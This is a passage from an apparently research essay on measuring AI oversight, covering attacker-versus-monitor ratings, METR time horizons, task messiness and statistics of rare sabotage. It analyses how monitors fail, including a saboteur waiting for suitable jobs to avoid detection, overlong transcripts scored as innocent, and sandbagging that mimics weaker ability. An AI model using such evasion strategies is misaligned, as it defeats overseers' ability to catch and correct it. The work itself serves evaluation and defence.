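$$(\beta_A - \beta_M)\log 2$$

Oversight gets weaker if $\beta_A$ is larger, even though the ratio hasn't moved.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured such slopes in four games. They gave up to 14 models two Elo ratings each, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to defeat oversight. They compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between models' answers. They expected the rating in a game to stay flat until models were able to play, then rise in a straight line with the general rating, and level off when extra intelligence no longer helped.

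In Mafia, one hidden player tries to avoid being voted out by five others. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In Backdoor Code, a model adds a hidden fault to a program that must still pass its tests, and an overseer inspects the code. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

| Game | Attacker's rating as general ability rises | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
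|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated the win rates in the last column from the fitted lines rather than observing them, and they assumed that no rating levels off. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so no pair had a gap of 400. The result for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

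The estimates are also based on a chain of overseers rather than a single monitor. A weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the slopes are 1 and the overseer would win half its matches against the final system directly. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps, all succeed 52 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game, so a single monitor would do no better than the table shows, and often worse.

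Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to sabotage by a software agent, and the only one in which attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger attackers earned higher ratings because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models. A single ability $a_i$ combines the completion and evasion rates, so we can't tell from a rising rating which of them has changed.

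The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research* has newer data from LinuxArena, a set of control tests. It ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both attacker and monitor, making 36 pairings, and fitted a rating for each model in each role. It excluded runs in which the attacker neither completed the side task nor got caught. The fit matches each model's overall results by construction, so a better test is whether the 12 ratings reproduce the results of the 36 separate pairings, which they did only imperfectly. Some of the misses could be noise, since each pairing had at most 60 attack runs, and three of 60 honest runs determined the 5 percent false-positive threshold.

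The direction of the trend depended on the prompts. When every model used the same simple prompts, attackers gained 14 Elo points on monitors for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure combining many benchmarks. After an automated researcher improved the prompts on both sides, monitors gained 16 points on attackers. Five index points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to a footnote, so per doubling monitors lost about 70 Elo points to attackers with the simple prompts and gained about 80 with the improved ones. After three doublings, a monitor that starts out winning half its matches would win 23 percent with the simple prompts and 80 percent with the improved ones.

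With six models and wide error bars, the data are also compatible with no trend. The researchers have low to medium confidence in these results and think their elicitation was probably insufficient. They note that refusals can also make a strong attacker look weak. Deliberate underperformance can have the same effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a model that underperformed uniformly looked like an ordinary, less capable model, and they could detect the underperformance only by comparing the model with its own past results.

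### Ratings have no hours in them

The model's predictions stay the same if every agent and every monitor gains 100 points, or if every agent gains 100 points and every task becomes 100 points less favourable to agents. An agent and a monitor both rated 1,200 are therefore equal only relative to whichever task the researchers chose as neutral. The difference between two agents' ratings is meaningful, and so is the pace at which agents and monitors improve on a fixed set of tasks, but a rating of 1,200 doesn't correspond to any number of hours.

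Peters's solution was to have people play both roles. Researchers could give security specialists 1, 4 or 16 hours to attack or monitor, rate them alongside the models, and report that a model attacks as well as a specialist with four hours. These hours would still differ from METR's unit, because they are the time a person was given for the contest, while METR measures the time a person takes to finish a task. The method would also require people with both sets of skills, and enough matches to rate them at each time limit.

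The unit could also come from the tasks, if their length predicted their bias. Suppose $b = c - \gamma\log t$, so that longer tasks favour the monitor. A pairing would then have an even chance at the length

$$t_{50} = e^{c/\gamma}\left(\frac{h_A}{h_M}\right)^{\beta/\gamma}$$

This would be a time horizon for evasion, measured in human hours and calculated from two ordinary horizons. It requires $\gamma$ to be clearly above zero, and METR's side-task experiment gave no convincing evidence that it is.

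## Task mix and messiness

Any horizon for evasion would depend on which tasks the researchers chose, as ordinary horizons do. METR estimates, by resampling its existing tasks, that the choice of tasks can halve or double a horizon. In early 2026 it also published two direct comparisons, one after replacing part of the task suite and one after leaving part of it out.

### How far the suite moves a horizon

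For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53. It then measured 14 models again, including these six:

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
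| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new values lie inside the old 95% intervals, but the one for the November version of GPT-4 falls just below its old lower limit of 4.0 minutes. METR also changed its testing software when it changed the tasks. When it ran the old tasks on the new software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR thinks the software accounts for a small share of the changes and attributes most of them to the new tasks and to chance.

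The new suite also made the trend steeper. In the 21 months from the November version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks (four doublings) and 59-fold on the new ones (almost six). Switching to the new suite lowered the weakest models' horizons and raised the stronger models', which can happen because each model's horizon depends mostly on the tasks near its own limit. An unusually easy suite would have raised every model's horizon. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria.

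In the second comparison, METR refitted the curves without the roughly 15 percent of tasks it has made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that nearly five-hour drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench problems ask for optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at.

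A blog post, *How to game the METR plot*, found the same fragility in the original suite. Only 14 of its tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60 percent of the tasks of one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all of the tasks of two to four hours. There were only about six of these longer tasks, and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have held back from training the model in cybersecurity. If so, the measured horizon partly reflected Anthropic's caution rather than the length of task the model could handle.

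In the post's discussion, a reader reran the analysis without the tasks that take under a minute and found that human time explains about 51 percent of the variation in average success, compared with 83 percent on the full suite. One of METR's authors replied, correctly, that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this figure, which is why METR had added the short tasks. But an evaluator who cares only about jobs of several hours has to work with the weaker relationship.

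Tasks that are harder than their length predicts for one model also tend to be harder for others. After removing the effect of length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models' performance across tasks. Some property other than length therefore makes tasks easier or harder, and a suite can contain too many of either kind.

### The same method in other domains

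Horizons vary far more between domains than between versions of one suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated them for nine existing benchmarks, almost entirely from published scores. Where a benchmark had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Where a benchmark had only an overall percentage, METR assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the actual one. For multiple-choice questions, it added a term for lucky guesses.

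On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25 percent. The shortcut becomes risky when a model's score is far from 50 percent. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 percent of a set of tasks that each take a person ten minutes. Its horizon is six seconds with a slope of 0.3, one minute with a slope of 0.6, and two and a half minutes with a slope of 1.

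| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics, programming and METR's own suite | 50 to 200 minutes | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use (working through screens and web pages) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar pace, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by time between failures | Doubles about every 20 months |
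| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

The gap in computer use had a cause unrelated to task length. OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks in that row, attributes 75 percent of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Physical work lagged even further, and one METR researcher later put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

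Agents have since caught up on the original OSWorld, where the best now complete 79 to 83 percent of tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested the same kind of agent on 108 longer office workflows, with information that is spread over several programs and can change during the work. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest agent tested, completed 20.6 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the workflows that should take a person less than 45 minutes, and no agent in that comparison completed any that should take more than 163 minutes. Success falls as human time increases, as the method requires, but it is well below 50 percent even on the shortest workflows, so estimating a 50% horizon would mean extrapolating to tasks shorter than those in the suite. The best agents' measured success at using a computer is therefore about 80 percent or 20 percent, depending on the suite.

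In some domains, task length barely predicts whether a model will succeed. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but METR considered the relationship between video length and success too weak to support an estimate. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

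On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with the price clients paid for a job. This is the more surprising case because price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and the skills are close to those in METR's suite. Half a year later, the METR researcher who led the study still did not know the reason. Anyone building a sabotage suite would also be tempted to substitute something else for human time, such as the number of lines changed or the length of the transcript, because real timings are so expensive. The SWE-Lancer result is a reason to check first whether the substitute predicts success rates.

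*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers made 60,845 evaluations of AI output on tasks from across the labour market, found a much shallower slope than METR's. Errors in the time estimates could flatten a slope, but when the study added such errors to simulated data, they did not seem large enough to explain the gap. With a shallow slope, a small improvement in performance produces a large change in the time horizon. If an agent's odds of success rise by half, its horizon doubles at a slope of 0.6 and grows almost eightfold at a slope of 0.2.

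As a safeguard, METR excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Nguyen and Fithian propose two checks that would suit any new domain. The first, predictiveness, is whether human time predicts which tasks are hard for AI systems. The second, comparability, is whether multiplying human time by a given factor increases difficulty by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Evaluators could apply both checks to monitor evasion before reporting any time horizons.

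The method has transferred well to at least one domain close to sabotage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons for hacking tasks at an 80 percent success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.7 months in February 2026, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November, and two newer models then exceeded both trends. Hacking suits the method because an attack on a test system either works or fails, and security experts can estimate how long it should take them. However, these horizons only measure whether an agent can finish an attack, so an agent with a long horizon could still be easy to catch.

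### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues use "messiness" to mean features of real work that benchmark tasks tend to lack. They listed 16 such features that they thought were common in real jobs and likely to trouble agents. Two contractors and a researcher then labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and each task scored one point for every feature it had.

| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from or represents a real job, and nobody has simplified it |
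| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something irreplaceable, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A below-average professional could well make an early mistake that permanently lowers the possible score |
| Changing environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
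| Unclear causes | The agent can hardly tell whether its own actions produced an effect |
| Human scoring | A program alone cannot score the result |
| Implicit requirements | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | Missing information about the scoring makes the best course of action uncertain |
| Exploited weaknesses | Opponents take advantage of anything the agent does badly |
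| No means of checking | The task provides no way to verify an answer along the way |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others or run several live processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent must become permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it could not know beforehand |
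| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To separate messiness from length, the study subtracted the success rate predicted by each HCAST task's length from its actual success rate, then compared the difference with the task's messiness score. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length didn't. This is a large effect in terms of horizons. If two more messiness points cut the hypothetical agent's success rate on four-hour tasks from 50 percent to 34, a messy four-hour task is about as hard for it as an ordinary 12-hour task. The straight-line estimate can't hold over the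 whole scale, since nine extra points would take the agent's success rate below zero.

The list of messiness factors probably overstates the effect of messiness, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that models of the time seemed to struggle with. They warn that corrections for messiness may work less well for much older or newer models. Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks are messy, so it is hard to separate the effect of messiness from that of length.

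Kwa and colleagues made one task messier by giving its files meaningless names and removing a report's name from the instructions. The agent had to search a set of folders for a fact in that report. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 percent to 50 percent. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name exactly as the instructions gave it, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely. The experiment covered only one task with about a hundred runs, but it suggests that what confuses people does not always confuse models.

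Success rates were lower on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. On tasks of under an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in the messier half. No task in that half scores above 8 points for messiness, so these results don't show whether the same holds for work that scores 12.

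### Passing the tests and doing the job

Automatic scoring is the messiness factor with the best recent evidence. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if the project's tests pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests.

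Maintainers are sometimes inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written fixes and corrected for how often they rejected those. After this correction, maintainers still rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* reports that acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and that maintainers' reasons included poor code quality and damage to unrelated code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejected fixes had failed to solve the underlying problem, so taste alone does not explain the gap.

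METR does not call this a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, while a human contributor would get comments and try again. Even so, having people judge the work would change a horizon considerably. If this lowered the hypothetical agent's success rate on four-hour tasks from 50 percent to 26 percent, its horizon would shrink from 4 hours to about 40 minutes.

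Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, and those tests can reject a correct solution that takes a different approach. These errors make agents look weaker. They can partly cancel the errors that make agents look stronger, but the overall score then doesn't show how often each kind occurs. Accepting a bad solution is also far more dangerous to an overseer than rejecting a good one.

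Some damage doesn't count toward a task's score. *OSWorld 2.0* added checks for side effects to some of its workflows. In one, an agent could upload a software project as asked and expose a secret key in one of its files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Neither agent was sabotaging anything. A scorer that checked only the requested result could pass the first run, even though the leaked key may be what matters most to an overseer.

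### Monitored work is messy

Several of the 16 factors apply to sabotage under a competent monitor. Mistakes are hard to reverse, because one flag can end the run and lead people to check the agent's earlier work. The monitor acts as an opponent that benefits from every slip. The agent usually sees neither its suspicion score nor the threshold, so the scoring is unclear and it can't check how it is doing. In a real company, colleagues also edit the same files and security staff change the monitor.

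METR's SHUSHCAST test had little messiness, because the environment in its main tasks seldom changes and a single mistake seldom causes failure. Its agents faced a hidden threshold, but being flagged affected only that run's score. Results from such a suite could be wrong in either direction, because messiness can hinder the monitor as well as the agent.

A messier setting can increase undetected sabotage even when it makes side tasks harder to complete. Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores for innocent runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and sabotage raises the average score by 2. With the threshold set at a 5 percent false-positive rate, the monitor catches 64 percent of completed side tasks. If the agent completes 70 percent of its side tasks, 25 percent of runs contain undetected sabotage. In a messier setting, honest agents make more false starts and unexplained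 changes, so scores vary more. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 for both kinds of run, the threshold has to rise to keep the same false-positive rate, and the monitor catches 38 percent. Even if the agent then completes only 50 percent of its side tasks, undetected sabotage rises to 31 percent of runs.

Length is also a poor guide to which runs can do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. According to the same study, long runs are often just the result of repeated failures, which can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. A suite that sorts runs by length would give the two actions with outside effects no more weight than the other 96.

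How naturally a side task fits its main task may matter more to detection than either task's length, since METR's monitors fairly often identified the extra activity but classified it as part of the main task. If a task suite doesn't control for fit, its results can show an apparent effect of length where none exists. For example, side tasks that fit might go unflagged 60 percent of the time and those that don't fit 10 percent of the time, regardless of length. If eight of ten short side tasks fit but only two of ten long ones do, the short tasks would go unflagged 50 percent of the time on average and the long ones 20 percent. This difference would look like a time horizon for evasion, even though it came entirely from fit.

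Researchers could guard against this by rating fit as Kwa and colleagues rated messiness. Before any agent runs, people who have read only the main task's instructions could rate how much each visible action would surprise them. The suite would then need side tasks of every length at every level of fit. But a rater who judges whether an action looks out of place is doing nearly the same work as the monitor, so fit might predict evasion only because their judgments are similar. A monitor less like the raters could rank the tasks differently. Ratings of fit also have no unit of time, so even if they predicted evasion well, they would not give a horizon in hours.

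### When the agent can choose

A suite average describes an agent that has to attempt whatever side task it gets. Suppose a suite has ten side tasks, and an agent gets away with nine of them 5 percent of the time and with the tenth 90 percent of the time. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.05 + 0.90}{10} = 0.135$$

or 13.5 percent. An agent that recognises the tenth and attempts nothing else succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts. An imperfect chooser still does much better than the average. If it picks the tenth task half the time and one of the others the rest of the time, it succeeds in 47.5 percent of attempts.

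*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) describes a related problem with customer-service benchmarks, where a simple average over airline, retail and telecom tasks can make an agent look strong because it does well in the easier domains. That error is limited in ordinary work because the agent's employer chooses the jobs. A saboteur doesn't choose its main tasks either, but it can do honest work until a suitable one arrives. If one job in ten offers an opening like the tenth side task, the saboteur has a more than 90 percent chance of meeting at least one within 22 jobs.

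Waiting also makes the agent harder to find. Over 1,000 jobs, an agent that attempted sabotage every time would succeed about 135 times and fail 865 times, and many of those failures would raise a flag. An agent that acted only on the suitable tenth of jobs would succeed about 90 times and fail about 10 times. It would do two thirds as much damage with about one percent of the failures, and the overseer might never learn that anything was wrong. A test result of 13.5 percent, though accurate for the suite, would be a badly misleading estimate of the risk.

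This matters only if success depends more on the task than on luck, as it clearly does for ordinary work. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of the same AI system on the same task and found that all runs had the same result in 83 percent of cases. Under the standard curve, which treats runs as independent, the expected figure is about 60 percent. No comparable figure exists for evasion. An agent also has to know which tasks suit it. Peters planned to measure this skill but published no results.

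Averages over unlike tasks can also mislead about how risk changes during a single run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve cannot separate how the risk of failure changes during a task from how tasks differ from one another. The same holds for the risk of being caught. Suppose that a monitor has a 50 percent chance of catching a saboteur in each hour on half of all jobs, and a 1 percent chance on the other half. Across all jobs, the monitor catches 26 percent of the saboteurs in the first hour but only 4 percent of those still uncaught in the fifth. The rate falls because the later hours contain mostly jobs of the second kind, while the risk within each job stays constant. The average alone could wrongly suggest that the monitor becomes less effective as runs get longer, or that agents become more careful. Repeated runs of the same jobs would reveal the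 two groups.

Reporting the task with the highest rate is not a sufficient remedy, because that rate can be high by chance. If ten side tasks all had a true success rate of 13.5 percent and the evaluator ran each one six times, at least one task would show a rate of a third or more nearly nine times out of ten. The evaluator would therefore need to identify apparent weak spots in one set of runs and measure them again in a new set. To model the agent's own choice, the evaluator could let the agent decline any side task, score only the tasks it attempts, and report how many it declined.

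Overseers who can recognise the kind of job on which their monitor fails can also choose to keep it for people or send every such run to a human reviewer. In the example above, withholding that kind of job from the agent would cut its best available success rate from 90 percent to 5 percent, while the suite average would fall only from 13.5 percent to 5 percent.

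## Success rates other than 50 percent

A 5 percent chance of undetected sabotage may still be too high for an overseer if the agent gets many attempts, and unattended work may need a success rate close to 100 percent. A 50% horizon answers neither concern. For ordinary work, the rate an overseer needs depends on costs. If a success saves $V$ hours and an unnoticed failure costs $L$ hours, handing over the job pays only when

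$$p > \frac{L}{L+V}$$

Fifty percent is the break-even success rate only if a failure wastes as much time as a success saves. If a success saves one hour and a failure wastes 50, the agent has to succeed 98 percent of the time. METR likewise accepts that some tasks that are critical or hard to check need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating. Marcus objects to the time-horizon graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a 50 percent bar does not address reliability at all and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent.

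### Horizons far from the middle of the curve

For the hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds and a 5% horizon of about 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. Both numbers come from the shape of the curve. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its suite can't be used to check the 540-hour figure. The suite has 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, but an agent that always failed one of them would have a success rate below 99% on those tasks.

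The logistic curve is also symmetric in log time, so

$$t_p \times t_{1-p} = h^2$$

The example agent's 95% horizon is about two minutes (4 hours divided by 135), and its 5% horizon is 540 hours (4 hours multiplied by 135). Failures on two-minute tasks therefore affect what the curve predicts for jobs that take months. METR acknowledges a milder version of this problem, in which a model that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. This can happen because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately. One of the method's developers recommends that anyone with enough tasks fit a more flexible curve, which only has to fall as tasks get longer. METR's suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

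Another option is to drop the fixed rate and find the task length at which an agent succeeds as often as people do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how unstable this estimate can be when the success curves for the agent and for people meet far outside the data. The horizon in the title is about 840,000 years. If people with better incentives would do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

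### How the slope moves the horizon

METR's regularization error shows how much a small change in slope can matter. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose each model's curve by maximising

$$C \times \text{loglik} - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

instead of the log-likelihood alone. Penalties of this kind can keep a fit from following noise, but this one pulled every slope towards zero, where task length would make no difference. Strong models succeed on most of the suite, so the data mainly fix the upper part of their curves. Suppose a curve has to pass through 80 percent at 70 minutes. With a slope of 0.60 it reaches 50 percent at 11.8 hours, and with a slope of 0.55 it does so at 14.5 hours. For weak models, most tasks lie beyond the horizon, and a flatter curve tends to shorten the 50% horizon instead. The error also generally lowered 80% horizons. METR left the penalty in its code for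 convenience but set $C$ to 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve too. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9 percent success reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50 percent. To reduce this penalty, the fit lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks, which flattens the curve and moves its 50 percent point to longer tasks. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Only Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite, had a large drop in its 50% horizon.

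In a sabotage test, failures on short tasks would be routine, because a monitor catches some of even the shortest side tasks. Those failures would push the standard curve strongly toward a shallow slope, which could greatly overstate the horizon.

METR compared the standard curve with 11 alternatives. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Some had thicker tails and so predicted more failures on short tasks, and others averaged the observed success rates at nearby lengths. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35 percent, and lengthened their 80% horizons, by up to 100 percent. These differences are small compared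 with the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from about 5 hours to more than 60 hours and mostly reflects the choice of tasks.

To see which curve predicted best, METR left out each model's results on one task family at a time, fitted the curve to that model's other results (or to all models' remaining results, if they shared a slope), and predicted the missing ones. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, so the noise from estimating separate slopes outweighed any real differences they captured.

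If all models share a slope, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for the shared-slope fit imply a slope of about 0.84 and, for Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 96 minutes. In the standard fit, which estimates each model's slope separately, Opus 4.6 had twice GPT-5.2's 50% horizon but almost the same 80% horizon. A shared-slope fit cannot produce that pattern, which may partly be noise in the two slope estimates.

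The change from 0.6 to 0.84 has much larger effects far from 50 percent. For the agent with a 4-hour horizon:

| Success rate | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds | 1 minute |
| 98% | 22 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 20% | 40 hours | 21 hours |
| 5% | 540 hours | 130 hours |
| 1% | 8,500 hours | 950 hours |

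Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope generally predicts better than METR's separate ones. They improved on it by letting the curve bend in the same way for all 26 AI systems. Their point estimates were better on all 12 measures of prediction, including the ones for the 50 and 80 percent horizons. METR had tried a flexible curve without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each system. The improvement was clearest at success rates above about 40 percent, so it doesn't show which curve would best describe rare successes.

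### The dispute over 80 percent horizons

An "80% horizon" could refer to the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or to the average success rate over all tasks of that length. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks that each take a person an hour. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 (80 percent) on the typical task, 16 times better (98 percent) on the easy one and 16 times worse (20 percent) on the hard one, so its average success rate is 66 percent. The agent has a one-hour 80% horizon for typical tasks, but an overseer who gives it one of the three at random should expect it to succeed only about two times in three.

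*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The post refits the data with a Bayesian version of item response theory, in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes when success is averaged over tasks, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50 percent. Using the average would delay the predicted date of a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed trend.

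In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the average. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR's number describes a typical task, but also doubted that it equals the average.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the average is the right quantity, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Barry suspects that the two Bayesian models disagree because METR has only estimated human times for some tasks. If someone guesses one hour for a task that takes four, the task looks unusually hard for its length. The post counts such errors as variation in difficulty, which lowers its 80% horizons. Barry estimated the noise separately for tasks with measured times and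 defined his horizons on those tasks alone. His explanation is tentative, since he had only skimmed the other model's code and had not yet published his own.

METR's comparison of curves includes LOESS, a check that needs no model of task difficulty. It fits short straight lines to the success rates observed around each task length. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6 under this method, close to the standard curve's 70. The post's estimate for the best models is roughly 6 minutes. The observed success rates therefore favour METR's figure as an average over its own suite, although they can't correct for errors in the human times.

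When success is rare, variation in difficulty has the opposite effect and raises the average success rate. If the odds of success on a typical task are 1 to 19, a 5 percent chance, and the odds on other tasks are again 16 times higher or lower, the average success rate is 17 percent. Testing only typical side tasks would then understate the average rate of undetected sabotage by a factor of more than three.

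The gap between benchmarks and real work would remain even with better statistics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that 80% horizons based on METR's results are 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for work inside Google. But Naam inferred the METR-based horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so errors in that conversion could account for some of the gap.

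### What rare outcomes require

METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. METR gives no derivation, but the number fits a standard calculation. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score is reasonable evidence of a rate above 99 percent. METR's whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks, and a perfect score on its 31 tasks of eight hours or more would be compatible with a true success rate of 91 percent. Running the same tasks more often would help little, because repeated runs of one task usually have the same result.

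The error rate in the labels must also be far below 1 percent. If 2 percent of tasks are broken, even a perfect agent scores 98 percent, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. METR adds that many of the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It still expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. This is weak evidence, since METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curves.

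The equivalent for rare sabotage would be about 300 varied side tasks in each range of lengths. If an agent never succeeded undetected, its true rate would probably be below 1 percent. If it did so on 15 tasks, the 95 percent interval would run from about 3 to 8 percent. METR's side-task experiment had nine tasks, and the later collection used by Yong and colleagues had 44.

Label errors matter just as much at this end of the scale. Let $r$ be the true rate of undetected success and $f$ the share of other runs that the evaluators wrongly count as undetected successes. If they miss no real successes, the measured rate is

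$$r + (1-r)f$$

With $r$ and $f$ both at 1 percent, the measured rate is almost 2 percent, and about half of the apparent successes are false. The monitor can cause such errors by failing to process a run. METR scores a run as innocent if its transcript is too long for the monitor. If this happened to 2 percent of an agent's completed side tasks at every length, at least 2 percent would always go uncaught. The 1% horizon would then be infinite, even if the monitor caught everything it could read.

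False alarms limit how high the measured evasion rate can go. A monitor with a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag about 5 percent of side tasks even if they left no trace. The measured evasion rate would therefore stop at about 95 percent, and there would be no 99 percent evasion horizon at any task length.

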